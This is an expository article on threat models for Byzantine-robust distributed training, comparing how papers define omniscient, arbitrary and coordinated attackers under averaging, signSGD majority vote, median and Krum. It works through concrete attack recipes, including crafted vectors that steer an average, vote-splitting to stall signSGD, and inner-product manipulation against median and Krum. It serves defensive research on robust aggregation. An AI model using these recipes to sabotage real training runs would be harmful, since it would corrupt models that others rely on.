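# Omniscient and strongest-damage adversaries in distributed learning: how threat models define the attacker

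## Distributed training and the Byzantine worker

Distributed learning is the training of one model on many machines. Each machine, or worker, computes updates from its own share of the data, and usually a central server combines them. Engineers train this way because datasets and models have outgrown single computers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues mention in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that Google reportedly used 16,000 processors for one image classifier as early as 2012. More machines also mean more failures. A Byzantine worker is a machine that may send the server anything, and many papers study which ways of combining updates still produce a usable model when some workers are Byzantine. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of Blanchard and colleagues' work, lists software bugs, network delays and skewed local data as causes of Byzantine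 behaviour, alongside deliberate attack.

A method's robustness depends on its threat model, the assumptions its designers make about the attacker. A proof of robustness covers only attackers that fit those assumptions.

### One round of training

Training looks for parameters that make a loss function small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. An exact gradient would require a pass over all the data, so workers estimate it from random samples. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In the version that Blanchard and colleagues analyse, a round goes as follows:

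1. The server sends the current parameter vector $x_t$ to all $Q$ workers.
2. Each honest worker draws a random sample of data and computes the gradient on that sample. The result is noisy but correct on average.
3. Every worker $i$ sends a vector $V_i$ to the server.
4. The server applies an aggregation rule $F$, which turns all the vectors into one.
5. The server updates the parameters: $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t F(V_1, \dots, V_Q)$, where $\gamma_t$ is the step size.

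If a worker stays silent, the server counts its vector as zero. The server itself never fails in this model.

The usual choice for $F$ is the plain average, and a single worker can move an average anywhere. Suppose there are three workers and one parameter. Two honest workers send 2 and 4. The third wants the server to act on −10, so it sends $3 \times (-10) - (2 + 4) = -36$, and the average is $(2 + 4 - 36)/3 = -10$. More generally, Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server uses any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector. The server could protect itself by giving that worker a weight of zero, but it would first have to identify the Byzantine worker. The survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) gives the same recipe and notes a drawback for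 the attacker: with many workers, the false message becomes very large and therefore easy to spot.

To hit its target, the third worker needed to know the 2 and the 4. If it had misjudged their sum by 3, it would have missed by 1. But an attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need this information. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) observe in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* that one faulty worker can corrupt an SGD model at any time by sending an infinite gradient.

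### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied processors that send inconsistent information to their peers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story and gave it its name. In a note on the 1982 paper, Lamport recalls that the success of Dijkstra's dining philosophers had taught him the value of presenting a problem as a story. His generals were originally Albanian, but he changed this after Jack Goldberg reminded him that there were Albanians outside Albania.

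In the story, divisions of an army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow an agreed algorithm, which has to work even though the traitors "may do anything they wish". The sender of an ordinary ("oral") message controls its whole content, so a traitor can send any possible message and can tell different generals different things. Lamport and colleagues show that, with oral messages, the loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two thirds of the total.

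In the case of three generals, suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so no rule he follows can be right in both. Training with a server avoids this problem because each worker reports to one reliable server and cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. This is why limits of one half, instead of one third, on the fraction of Byzantine workers are common in the learning literature.

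Lamport and colleagues (1982) never state what a traitor knows, but many later authors treat omniscience as part of the original concept. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025), for instance, attributes "omniscient, arbitrarily colluding attackers" to the 1982 definition. Lamport and colleagues do allow collusion, since one traitor may forge another's signature in their section on signed messages. They also distinguish random malfunction from what they call malicious intelligence, such as a human operating a working processor in order to disrupt the system. But their solution with signed messages depends on a limit to what traitors know, because a traitor who knew the loyal generals' signing secrets could forge their orders.

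The machine learning version of the Byzantine model included omniscience by 2017 at the latest. Blanchard and colleagues give Byzantine workers "full knowledge of the system", including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other workers propose, and let them collaborate. I think this addition is easiest to understand by looking at where randomness enters.

In the generals' problem with oral messages, the algorithm is deterministic and must work for every message the traitors could send, including any that an all-knowing traitor would choose. In training, the honest messages are random draws and the guarantees concern averages and probabilities, so it matters whether the attacker picks its message before or after seeing the draws.

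### Voting on signs

An average is fragile because nothing limits the size of a message. One remedy is to discard size altogether. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, proposed this mainly to save bandwidth: workers send one bit per parameter in place of a 32-bit number, and the server replies with one bit per parameter too. Robustness became a central theme in the follow-up paper by Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues. A round of signSGD with majority vote has these steps:

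1. Each worker computes a stochastic gradient on its own sample.
2. It keeps only the sign of each coordinate, +1 or −1, and sends the signs to the server.
3. The server adds up the signs, coordinate by coordinate.
4. It sends back the sign of each sum, which is the majority's verdict.
5. Every worker moves each parameter by a fixed step $\eta$ against that verdict.

Suppose five workers estimate one coordinate of a gradient whose true value is +0.4. Four honest workers estimate 1.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6, so they vote +1, +1, −1 and +1. The fifth worker is Byzantine and votes −1. The votes sum to +1, so the server announces +1 and the parameter moves in the right direction. Voting limits the Byzantine worker's influence to a single −1, whereas under plain averaging it could have sent −1,000.

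If the attacker also controls the worker that estimated 0.2, the votes become +1, −1, −1, +1 and −1. Their sum is −1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. A majority that differs from the true gradient's sign is called a wrong aggregation. The attacker needed only two of the five workers because one honest worker had the wrong sign by chance.

### How often an honest worker gets the sign right

So the honest workers' error rate matters as much as the number of attackers. Write $p$ for the sign accuracy, the probability that an honest worker's sign on a coordinate matches the true one. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of that coordinate,

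$$S = \frac{|g|}{\sigma},$$

where $g$ is the true gradient coordinate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the worker's estimate. A larger sample raises $S$: four times as much data per worker halves $\sigma$ and doubles the ratio.

Bernstein and colleagues bound the error under the assumption that the noise is unimodal (its distribution has a single peak) and symmetric about its mean:

$$1 - p \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{2} - \dfrac{S}{2\sqrt{3}} & \text{if } S \le \dfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}}, \\[2ex] \dfrac{2}{9S^2} & \text{if } S > \dfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}}. \end{cases}$$

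The proof is short. A worker gets the sign wrong only if noise pushes its estimate across zero, which takes a deviation of at least $|g|$ in one particular direction. By symmetry, the chance of that is half the chance of a deviation of at least $|g|$ in either direction. An inequality Gauss published in 1823 limits this two-sided chance for any single-peaked distribution, and halving its two cases gives the two cases above. They meet at $S = 2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.15$, where both equal one sixth. The last column below gives the exact error when the noise is Gaussian.

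| $S$ | Upper bound on $1-p$ | Exact $1-p$, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.460 |
| 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The probability $p$ that a worker votes for the correct sign falls towards one half as the gradient shrinks. The worker's possible estimates are centred on the true value. When that value is far from zero relative to the spread of the estimates, nearly all of them have the correct sign. As the true value approaches zero and the spread stays the same, more estimates have the wrong sign, until almost half do and the worker's vote is close to a coin toss.

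The result depends on the assumption about the noise. Bernstein and colleagues give a counterexample in which the gradient estimate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The true gradient is the mean, +4.1, but an honest worker votes −1 nine times out of ten, so adding honest workers makes a wrong majority more likely. To support the assumption, they plot gradient noise for three randomly chosen weights of resnet18, an image classifier, and find distributions close to unimodal and symmetric. Three weights are limited evidence, though averaging over a sample does tend to make noise more Gaussian.

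Low ratios are also normal. In the same resnet18 run, with samples of 128 images, every coordinate fell below $S = 2/\sqrt{3}$ by roughly epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass over the training data) and stayed there. Lamport and colleagues remarked that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither decision is bad. Something similar holds for a single coordinate, since a wrong sign does little harm where the slope is nearly flat. This is less reassuring when it applies to most coordinates for most of the run. Mengoli and colleagues cite earlier work in which Byzantine workers exploit small gradients to hinder learning.

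### The parts of a threat model

The examples so far have varied several assumptions at once. A full threat model fixes each of them:

- Knowledge: what the attacker can see, from its own data alone up to the true gradient and every honest message.
- Permitted messages: any vector at all under averaging, but only +1 or −1 per coordinate under signSGD. Yang and colleagues contrast Byzantine faults with crash faults, where a machine works correctly until it goes silent for good.
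- Coordination: whether the Byzantine workers choose their messages jointly. Suppose the server picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat this rule, one by dragging the average far away and the other by proposing exactly that average.
- Goal: to stop training from converging, say, or to steer it to a model of the attacker's choosing.
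- Number of attackers: $B$ out of $Q$ workers, or the fraction $\alpha = B/Q$. Some aggregation rules take an upper bound on $B$ as an input. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues set one such rule, Multi-Krum, to tolerate two attackers among seven workers, and it failed catastrophically once there were more.
- Timing: whether the attacker commits to its message before or after the honest workers have drawn their samples. Mengoli and colleagues let it see the honest gradients of the current round but not future values of the loss.

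Researchers fill in this list differently. Some assume the worst case, an attacker with all available knowledge, full coordination and the ability to send any message the channel allows. Others grade attackers by a flip probability $q$, the chance that an attacker sends the wrong sign on a coordinate. Still others assume attackers with limited knowledge or means, such as the blind multiplicative adversaries of Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, who must decide how to distort their gradient estimate before they see it.

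## What omniscient, arbitrary and coordinated each mean

"Omniscient" describes what the attacker knows when it acts, "arbitrary" describes what it may send, and "coordinated" means that the Byzantine workers choose their messages jointly. An attacker can have any one of these properties without the other two, though many papers use the terms almost interchangeably for a strong attacker.

### One property at a time

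An attacker can be omniscient without being arbitrary or coordinated. For example, a single Byzantine worker might see the true gradient and every honest message, but have hardware that lets it send only its honest vote or nothing. The true gradient is positive, and four honest workers have voted +1, +1, −1 and −1. The Byzantine worker's own vote would be +1, which would break the tie correctly, so it stays silent. A silent worker counts as zero, so there is no majority and the parameter doesn't change. Voting −1 would do more harm, but the worker's hardware prevents it, and there is no other Byzantine worker to do it instead.

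A worker with a faulty memory chip can send arbitrary messages without being omniscient or coordinated. It may send any pattern of bits, but it has no information about the gradient and does not coordinate with other workers. Blanchard and colleagues use "arbitrary" and "Byzantine" as synonyms and count software bugs among the causes, so "arbitrary" does not imply knowledge or intent.

A designer who calls a worker "arbitrary" can't rely on any regularity in its behavior, even a statistical one, so the term doesn't mean "random". If the designer knew that a worker's chip reversed each sign with probability 0.9, the server could reverse that worker's votes and gain a fairly good worker.

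An experiment by Mengoli and colleagues is an example of coordination alone. They used 27 workers to train an image classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each attacker computed a gradient on its own samples. A separate server took a majority vote among the attackers to estimate the gradient's true signs, and every attacker then sent the opposite signs.

Mengoli and colleagues call these attackers omniscient, but they read no honest messages, don't know the true gradient and follow one fixed rule. Suppose each attacker alone would get a sign right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 13 attackers, the largest group in the experiment, would then get it right about 77% of the time. In the other 23% of cases the whole group would help the honest workers by mistake. An attacker that knows the true gradient never makes this mistake. (In a smaller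 test on an artificial function, Mengoli and colleagues did give the attackers the exact gradient.)

### Strategies and guarantees

A strategy is a function from the attacker's information to its messages. Write $I$ for everything the attacker knows when it must act and $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of messages the channel allows. A coordinated attacker with $B$ workers uses one function for all of them:

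$$s : I \mapsto (m_1, \dots, m_B) \in \mathcal{M}^B.$$

Omniscience describes the adversary's information $I$. Arbitrariness means that any function into $\mathcal{M}^B$ is a possible strategy. Without coordination, each Byzantine worker $j$ applies its own function $s_j$ only to its own information $I_j$.

A guarantee is a claim about every strategy in some permitted set $\Sigma$:

$$\Pr_s[\text{training fails}] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } s \in \Sigma.$$

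The resilience condition of Blanchard and colleagues must hold for any random vectors the Byzantine workers might send, including vectors that depend on the honest ones. They report that the difficult part of their proof is the case where the server selects a Byzantine vector, because that vector's relation to the others is unknown.

Giving the attacker more information can only enlarge $\Sigma$, since a function need not depend on all of its input. If the permitted messages are the same, a guarantee against omniscient attackers therefore also covers the faulty memory chip, but a guarantee that covers the chip may not cover omniscient attackers.

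Coordination is harder to isolate. A guarantee that covers every combination of separate functions $s_1, \dots, s_B$ already covers plans that the attackers made in advance, such as "worker 1 always sends +1 and worker 2 always sends −1". Coordination adds only the sharing of information during training, and omniscient attackers already have all of that information. To model omniscient but uncoordinated attackers, a designer would have to exclude advance plans explicitly, for example by making all attackers use the same function.

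That restriction would rule out some real attacks. In *SIGNSGD: Fault-Tolerance to Blind and Byzantine Adversaries*, Akoun and Meyer (2022) programmed attackers that collect and add up the honest workers' signs. If the honest lead is too large to overturn, the attackers all vote against it. Otherwise, they split their votes to bring the total close to zero.

Suppose six honest workers vote four to two for +1, so that their votes sum to +2, and there are four attackers. Two attackers send −1 and cancel the lead. The remaining two send −1 and +1 and cancel each other. The total is zero, and in the software that Akoun and Meyer used, the sign of zero is zero, so the parameter doesn't move. Four attackers applying the same function to the same information would all have sent the same vote. (Four votes of −1 would have pushed the parameter the wrong way, but Akoun and Meyer's attackers aim for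 zero.)

### One fair bit

A simple game illustrates the effect of the attacker's knowledge. An honest worker draws $X$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker sends $Y$, also +1 or −1, and succeeds if $Y \ne X$.

A blind attacker must choose $Y$ without seeing $X$. If it sends +1 with probability $r$, it succeeds with probability

$$r \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - r) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

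whatever $r$ is. An informed attacker sees $X$ first, sends $Y = -X$ and always succeeds. Both attackers may send either value and neither has a partner. The only difference is who moves first.

The same comparison works for any protocol. Let $D(X, m)$ be 1 if the protocol fails when the honest draws are $X$ and the attacker sends $m$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_m \mathbb{E}_X[D(X, m)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_X\!\left[\max_m D(X, m)\right].$$

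On the left, the attacker picks one message before the honest workers draw, while on the right it sees each draw first and picks the best reply to it. In the bit game, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1.

If $X$ can take only one value, the two sides are equal. Omniscience therefore gives an attacker no extra power when a protocol is deterministic and its inputs are fixed. Suppose an omniscient attacker makes such a protocol fail. An attacker that knows nothing could send the same messages from a list fixed in advance. The honest machines are deterministic, so they would react as before and the protocol would fail again. A proof that covers every possible list of messages therefore covers the omniscient attacker too.

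This is why Lamport and colleagues could leave their traitors' knowledge unstated for oral messages.

The argument doesn't extend to random sampling, because a list of messages from one training run is tailored to the honest draws of that run, and the next run has different draws. It still applies to anything that doesn't vary between runs, such as the aggregation rule and the loss function. The loss function and the current parameters, which the server sends to every worker, together determine the true gradient. One possible strategy has the right loss function written into it, so a guarantee that covers every strategy covers attackers who know the true gradient, even if this is never stated. Nobody could write down such a strategy for a real dataset drawn from an unknown source, and attackers in experiments often have to estimate the gradient instead.

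### Does it help the attacker to toss coins?

In the bit game, a blind attacker gains nothing by choosing $Y$ at random. Mallick and Chebolu (2026) prove a similar result in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, where machines in a network hold private samples and one honest machine must decide which of two hypotheses produced them. Some of the other machines are Byzantine and may use private randomness.

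Let $\rho$ be the attacker's random seed and $e(\rho)$ the probability that the honest machine decides wrongly when the seed is $\rho$. The overall probability of error is the average of $e(\rho)$ over all seeds. For at least one seed, $e(\rho)$ is no smaller than this average, so the attacker could do at least as much damage by using that seed every time. Mallick and Chebolu conclude that their limit on what any protocol can achieve also holds against deterministic attackers.

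The argument relies on the designer choosing the protocol before the attacker chooses a strategy. If the honest worker in the bit game could pick $X$ after learning the attacker's strategy, it would always beat a predictable attacker by copying it, but an attacker that tossed a coin would still succeed half the time. Worst-case guarantees assume that the protocol is public and that the attacker can respond to it, so private randomness gives the attacker no advantage when success is measured as a probability or an average.

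### What can be known during a round

In training, an attacker can know a quantity only once it has a definite value. The quantities in one round take their values in this order:

1. Before training, the designer chooses the aggregation rule and the programs that the workers run. If the workers store their data in advance, the data have definite values too.
2. The server sends out the parameters $x_t$. The true gradient at $x_t$ now has a definite value, although no machine has computed it.
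3. The honest workers draw their samples and compute their messages.
4. The attacker sends its messages. In the strongest models it has already read the honest ones.
5. The server combines the messages. If its rule involves chance, it may make its random choices here or earlier.
6. The honest workers draw new samples for the next round. Until then, these samples don't exist.

An omniscient attacker acting at step 4 knows everything from steps 1 to 3. A threat model must specify separately whether the attacker also knows the server's random choices and future samples, and papers differ on this.

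Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, let the attacker know the random bits that the server generates. They use this to explain why a server can't protect itself by averaging a random subset of the messages. In the earlier three-worker example, the honest workers send 2 and 4, and the attacker wants the server to act on −10. If the server now averages two of the three messages, chosen at random, the attacker needs to send −22 when its message is averaged with the 2, and −24 when it is averaged with the 4. An attacker that knows the choice can send the exact number needed, while one that doesn't can send −23 and miss by half a unit in either case.

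The server leaves the attacker out of the subset a third of the time, and the attacker has no influence in those rounds. But Chen and colleagues allow the set of Byzantine machines to change from round to round, so an attacker that learned the server's choice early enough could take over a machine inside the subset.

Whether the attacker knows future samples affects how a proof works. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) lets each Byzantine vector depend on the vectors of all machines up to and including the current round, but not on later ones. Honest machines draw fresh samples every round, so their errors are zero on average regardless of what the attacker did before, and they largely cancel over many rounds. The server can therefore add up each machine's vectors over time and remove any machine whose total strays too far from a median of the totals.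 An attacker that knew the next samples could steer the parameters to a point where those samples were misleading. The honest errors would then no longer be zero on average, and this step of the proof would fail.

Chen and colleagues can't use that argument because, in their version of training, each machine stores its share of the data from the start and uses all of it in every round instead of drawing fresh samples. An attacker that knows all the data can work out what every honest machine would send at any parameter values, including those of later rounds. It can then choose its messages to lead training towards parameter values where the data are least representative. Chen and colleagues therefore prove that the combined gradient is close to the true one at all parameter values simultaneously, so the result holds wherever the attacker leads training.

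### Terms from distributed computing

Researchers in distributed computing have names for many of these differences. Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, defines most of the following terms for randomised versions of the generals' problem, in which the parties may toss coins:

- An oblivious adversary decides everything it will do before any coin lands, like the blind attacker in the bit game. This is the common usage; Efron works with the narrower term "static", for an adversary that chooses in advance which parties to corrupt but may react to events afterwards.
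- An adaptive adversary chooses which parties to corrupt while the protocol runs, using what it has seen so far.
- A full-information adversary sees every message and the internal state of every party. It can't see coins that the parties have yet to toss.
- A rushing adversary sees the current round's coins and honest messages before it has to send its own.
- A late adversary sees everything too, but with a delay of some number of rounds.

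Learning papers usually call an adversary omniscient if it has full information and is rushing. Adaptivity is separate because it concerns which machines the attacker controls. Efron notes that the distinction between static and adaptive adversaries is irrelevant for deterministic protocols. An adversary can foresee the whole run of such a protocol, so it is already in effect omniscient and has no need to wait before choosing which machines to control.

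When a protocol uses randomness, it can matter a great deal whether the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt in advance or during the run. Suppose the adversary has full information, is rushing and can corrupt a quarter of the $n$ parties. If it must choose them in advance, a protocol by Goldwasser, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan reaches agreement in a number of rounds that grows like $\log n$. If it can choose them during the run, Efron proves that every protocol needs a number of rounds that grows at least like $n / \log n$ in the worst case. Efron also describes a 1998 result by Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or, which shows that an adversary that sees everything can slow agreement down considerably even if it can only make parties crash and cannot send false messages.

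Learning papers rarely use this vocabulary, but it helps distinguish their assumptions. Alistarh and colleagues assume a rushing but static attacker, since the set of Byzantine machines never changes. Their method depends on this because it permanently excludes suspicious machines. An attacker that could move between machines would send an absurd vector from one group, get that group excluded, and move on to the next until no machines were left. Chen and colleagues allow such movement, and their server evaluates each round's messages afresh. In Efron's model, by contrast, a corrupted party stays corrupted for the rest of the run.

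### Five definitions compared

The table shows what the attacker may know and do in each of five papers. The numbers in the last row refer to the four clauses of Definition 2.1 in Mengoli and colleagues' paper.

| Paper | Knowledge | Messages | Coordination | Limits and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues (2017) | Full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the other workers' vectors | Any vector | Attackers can collaborate | The server's rule is deterministic, so it has no random choices to know |
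| Chen and colleagues (2017) | All data, all programs, the other machines' gradients and the server's random bits | Anything, or no message | Attackers can collude | A limited number of machines per round, possibly different ones each time; they can lie about stored data but not alter it |
| Alistarh and colleagues (2018) | All machines' vectors, up to and including the current round | Any vector | Attackers can collude within a round | A fixed set of fewer than half the machines |
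| Akoun and Meyer (2022) | The other workers' gradient values | Any value; under signSGD, either sign | Attackers may collude | None in the definition |
| Mengoli and colleagues (2025) | (2) The true gradient at each step; (3) the gradients that honest workers submit at that step; (4) current and past values of the loss | Either sign on each coordinate | (1) Attackers see one another's gradients before they vote | (4) No future values of the loss; the attackers' aim is to prevent convergence |

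All five definitions let the attacker see the honest messages of the current round, so all five attackers would always succeed in the bit game. On the other points, the definitions differ more in wording than in strength. Only Mengoli and colleagues list the true gradient as something the attacker knows, but a guarantee that covers every strategy also covers those that use the true gradient. Akoun and Meyer's definition doesn't mention the true gradient, but their proof relies on this, since its worst-case attackers know the gradient's sign and vote against it.

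Clause 1 of Definition 2.1 adds little to clauses 2 and 3, because an attacker that knows the true gradient and the honest votes gains little from its partners' noisy estimates. The clause matters when the true gradient is unavailable, as in the MNIST experiment, where the attackers had only one another's estimates.

Clause 3 is slightly ambiguous because Mengoli and colleagues write it with their symbol for the full gradient estimate, while honest workers in signSGD submit only signs. The ambiguity makes no difference for a single vote, since the server counts only signs.

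A paper can also restrict what "arbitrary" covers without weakening its guarantee. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets Byzantine vectors depend on everything sent so far, but assumes that they lie within a fixed distance of the true gradient, the same distance that bounds the honest workers' errors. This restriction excludes nothing important, because the server can easily catch vectors that lie much farther from the majority.

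### Statements of the assumption since 2025

Recent papers still differ on what a Byzantine attacker knows. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) follow the pattern of the five definitions. Attackers in what they call the strongest adversarial model know the aggregation method and the honest updates and can design a joint attack. Mallick and Chebolu give the attacker more knowledge in their hypothesis-testing problem. It may know which hypothesis is true, all the honest observations and the complete history, and it can read a round's honest messages before sending its own. But it controls only a limited number of machines, which are fixed before any data is drawn and never include the machine that must decide. Message signatures also prevent it from impersonating honest machines. Mallick and Chebolu define a protocol's error as the worst case over every permitted strategy, which matches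 the definition of a guarantee above.

In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker knows much less. They study federated learning, where the workers are clients who keep their data on their own devices. In their privacy definition, a Byzantine strategy is an arbitrary rule that may use randomness and collusion. But it can depend on the honest clients' data only through what the server published in earlier rounds, and the attackers can't observe the honest clients' communications.

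Xiang and colleagues set this limit because they require the server's published results to look almost the same if any one honest client's dataset is replaced by another, whatever the Byzantine strategy. An attacker that could read the honest data might send one vector if a certain patient appeared in a hospital's records and a different vector if not. Through those messages, the published model could then reveal whether the patient was in the records.

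The attackers in this definition are arbitrary and coordinated but not omniscient. They would succeed in the bit game only half the time. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless present their threat model as the classic notion of a Byzantine fault and cite the 1982 paper on the generals. Mengoli and colleagues attribute omniscience to that same paper.

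## The case for assuming the worst: defining the strongest attack on full gradients

Researchers who assume the worst case give the attacker full knowledge, free choice of messages and full coordination. They argue that if a guarantee is proved against every strategy, nobody has to predict what the attacker will do. They don't claim that real attackers are like this.

Forecasts are risky here because an attacker can respond to them. Suppose the server reverses the votes of the worker whose chip flips each sign with probability 0.9. An attacker that takes over this worker and knows about the correction can send correct votes, which the server will then make wrong.

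Write $D(s)$ for the damage that strategy $s$ does, and suppose a designer proves that $D(s) \le c$ for every permitted strategy. Any forecast of the attacker's behaviour amounts to a probability distribution $\pi$ over strategies, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[D(s)] \;\le\; \sup_{s \in \Sigma} D(s) \;\le\; c.$$

The guarantee therefore holds under every forecast, including a forecast of accidental hardware faults. But small expected damage under $\pi$ does not imply such a guarantee, because a strategy that is very unlikely under $\pi$ could still ruin the model.

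In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) average over the honest workers' random samples but never over Byzantine behaviour, because they think any safety-critical analysis should consider the worst that a Byzantine worker could do. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that the Byzantine model is "extremely harsh", but call it the gold standard of distributed computing because an algorithm that works under it will converge however the faulty machines behave.

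The argument only removes the need to predict how the attacker will behave. The theorems below still assume a limit on the number of attackers, and most also assume something about the honest workers' noise or data.

### What "strongest" means

The strongest attack is the strategy that maximises a stated damage function:

$$s^* \in \arg\max_{s \in \Sigma} D(s).$$

Suppose five honest workers send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there are two attackers. The honest messages have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. If the server averages all seven messages, the attackers can move the result anywhere, as a single attacker could in the earlier three-worker example. There is no strongest attack, because a larger number always does more damage.

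If the server takes the median, it uses the fourth-smallest of the seven messages. The median is 4 when both attackers send values above 5, and 2 when both send values below 1. Any other pair of messages leaves it between 2 and 4, so the squared error is at most 1, half the honest variance.

The damage function determines which of the two extremes is the stronger attack. They tie if damage means distance from the honest mean. But suppose the true gradient is 3 and damage means lost progress downhill. An output of 4 then gives a slightly longer step in the right direction, while an output of 2 gives a shorter one, so the attackers should send low values.

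The strongest attack is simple against a majority vote of signs, where each message has only two possible values. With full gradients, it depends on the aggregation rule and the damage function, and the literature uses at least four different damage functions.

### Whether the step still goes downhill

A sufficiently small step lowers the loss if the aggregate $F$ points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient $g$. In that case their inner product $\langle F, g \rangle$, the sum of the products of their coordinates, is positive. This suggests a damage function based on direction:

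$$D_{\text{dir}}(s) = 1 - \frac{\langle \mathbb{E}_s[F],\, g \rangle}{\|g\|^2}.$$

It is 0 if the aggregate equals the true gradient on average, 1 if the average step makes no progress, and more than 1 if the average step goes uphill.

Blanchard and colleagues require $D_{\text{dir}}(s) \le \sin\varphi < 1$ for every strategy, where $\varphi$ is an angle below 90 degrees. They call this property $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience. (Their $\alpha$ is the angle $\varphi$, not the attacker fraction, and their $f$ is the number of Byzantine workers, $B$.) If the average aggregate lies within a distance $r$ of $g$, its inner product with $g$ is at least $\|g\|^2 - r\|g\|$. Setting $\sin\varphi = r/\|g\|$ gives the condition, and $\varphi$ is the largest angle between $g$ and any vector within that distance. A second condition limits the aggregate's moments up to the fourth, so that rare but enormous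 steps can't prevent convergence.

Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum to meet both conditions. For each vector, the server adds up the squared distances to its $Q - B - 2$ nearest neighbours, and it selects the vector with the smallest total. A Byzantine vector can win only if it lies close to a group that includes honest vectors. Krum is resilient if $2B + 2 < Q$ and

$$\eta\,\sigma_{\text{tot}} < \|g\|, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(Q - B + \frac{B(Q-B-2) + B^2(Q-B-1)}{Q-2B-2}\right)},$$

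where $\sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the standard deviation of an honest gradient estimate, taken over all coordinates together. The angle then satisfies $\sin\varphi = \eta\,\sigma_{\text{tot}}/\|g\|$.

This requirement is hard to meet. With 11 workers, two of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 6, so the gradient must be about six times as long as the typical honest error. In the resnet18 run described earlier, every coordinate had a signal-to-noise ratio below 1.15 from roughly epoch 40, so the whole gradient was less than 1.15 times as long as the typical error. To meet Krum's condition there, each worker would have needed a sample at least 27 times as large, about 3,500 images per round instead of 128.

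More generally, the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so with a fixed sample size the condition eventually fails. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) studied attacks that exploit this and called them inner-product manipulation. The attacker tries to make the inner product negative, so that the average step goes uphill. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can read information at the server and at every honest worker.

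The median example shows this effect if we subtract 2.5 from every honest value. The honest workers then send −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with a mean of 0.5, and two attackers can move the median to −0.5. The squared error is still 1, but the parameter now moves in the wrong direction.

Xie and colleagues state a theorem for the median when attackers are just short of a majority, with $Q = 2B + 1$. In this case the attackers can bring the median down to the lowest honest value. Under their theorem, the attackers can make the inner product negative if every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{M-1}$. With 25 workers, 12 of them attackers, this threshold is $0.29\sigma$. If the noise is Gaussian, the attack can also work on larger gradients, because the lowest of 13 honest values lies on average $1.67\sigma$ below the true gradient.

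The theorem is too general as stated because it doesn't rule out very lopsided noise. Suppose honest workers send 5 with probability 0.999 and 1,005 with probability 0.001. The mean is 6 and $\sigma$ is about 31.6, so the threshold is 9.1 and the theorem applies. But 12 attackers among 25 workers can't push the median below the smallest honest value, so the median stays positive.

Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 25 workers. From the 100th epoch, they made 12 workers Byzantine when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum, the most that each rule permits. The attackers knew the true gradient, and training failed under both rules. Xie and colleagues stress that the earlier theorems are still correct, but describe them as limits on distance, which don't secure the direction of descent. Blanchard and colleagues' condition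 does concern direction and is stricter than the one Xie and colleagues propose, but Krum satisfies it only while the gradient is large compared with the noise.

### Distance from the honest mean

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure damage by distance, relative to how much the honest workers disagree:

$$D_{\text{dist}} = \frac{\|F(x_1, \dots, x_Q) - \bar{x}\|^2}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \text{ honest}} \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

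where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the honest vectors. A rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if this ratio never exceeds $\kappa$, whatever the vectors are and whichever $M$ of them are honest. They divide by the honest spread because disagreement among honest workers gives attackers cover.

The definition doesn't mention what the attacker knows. It doesn't need to, because it covers every possible list of messages.

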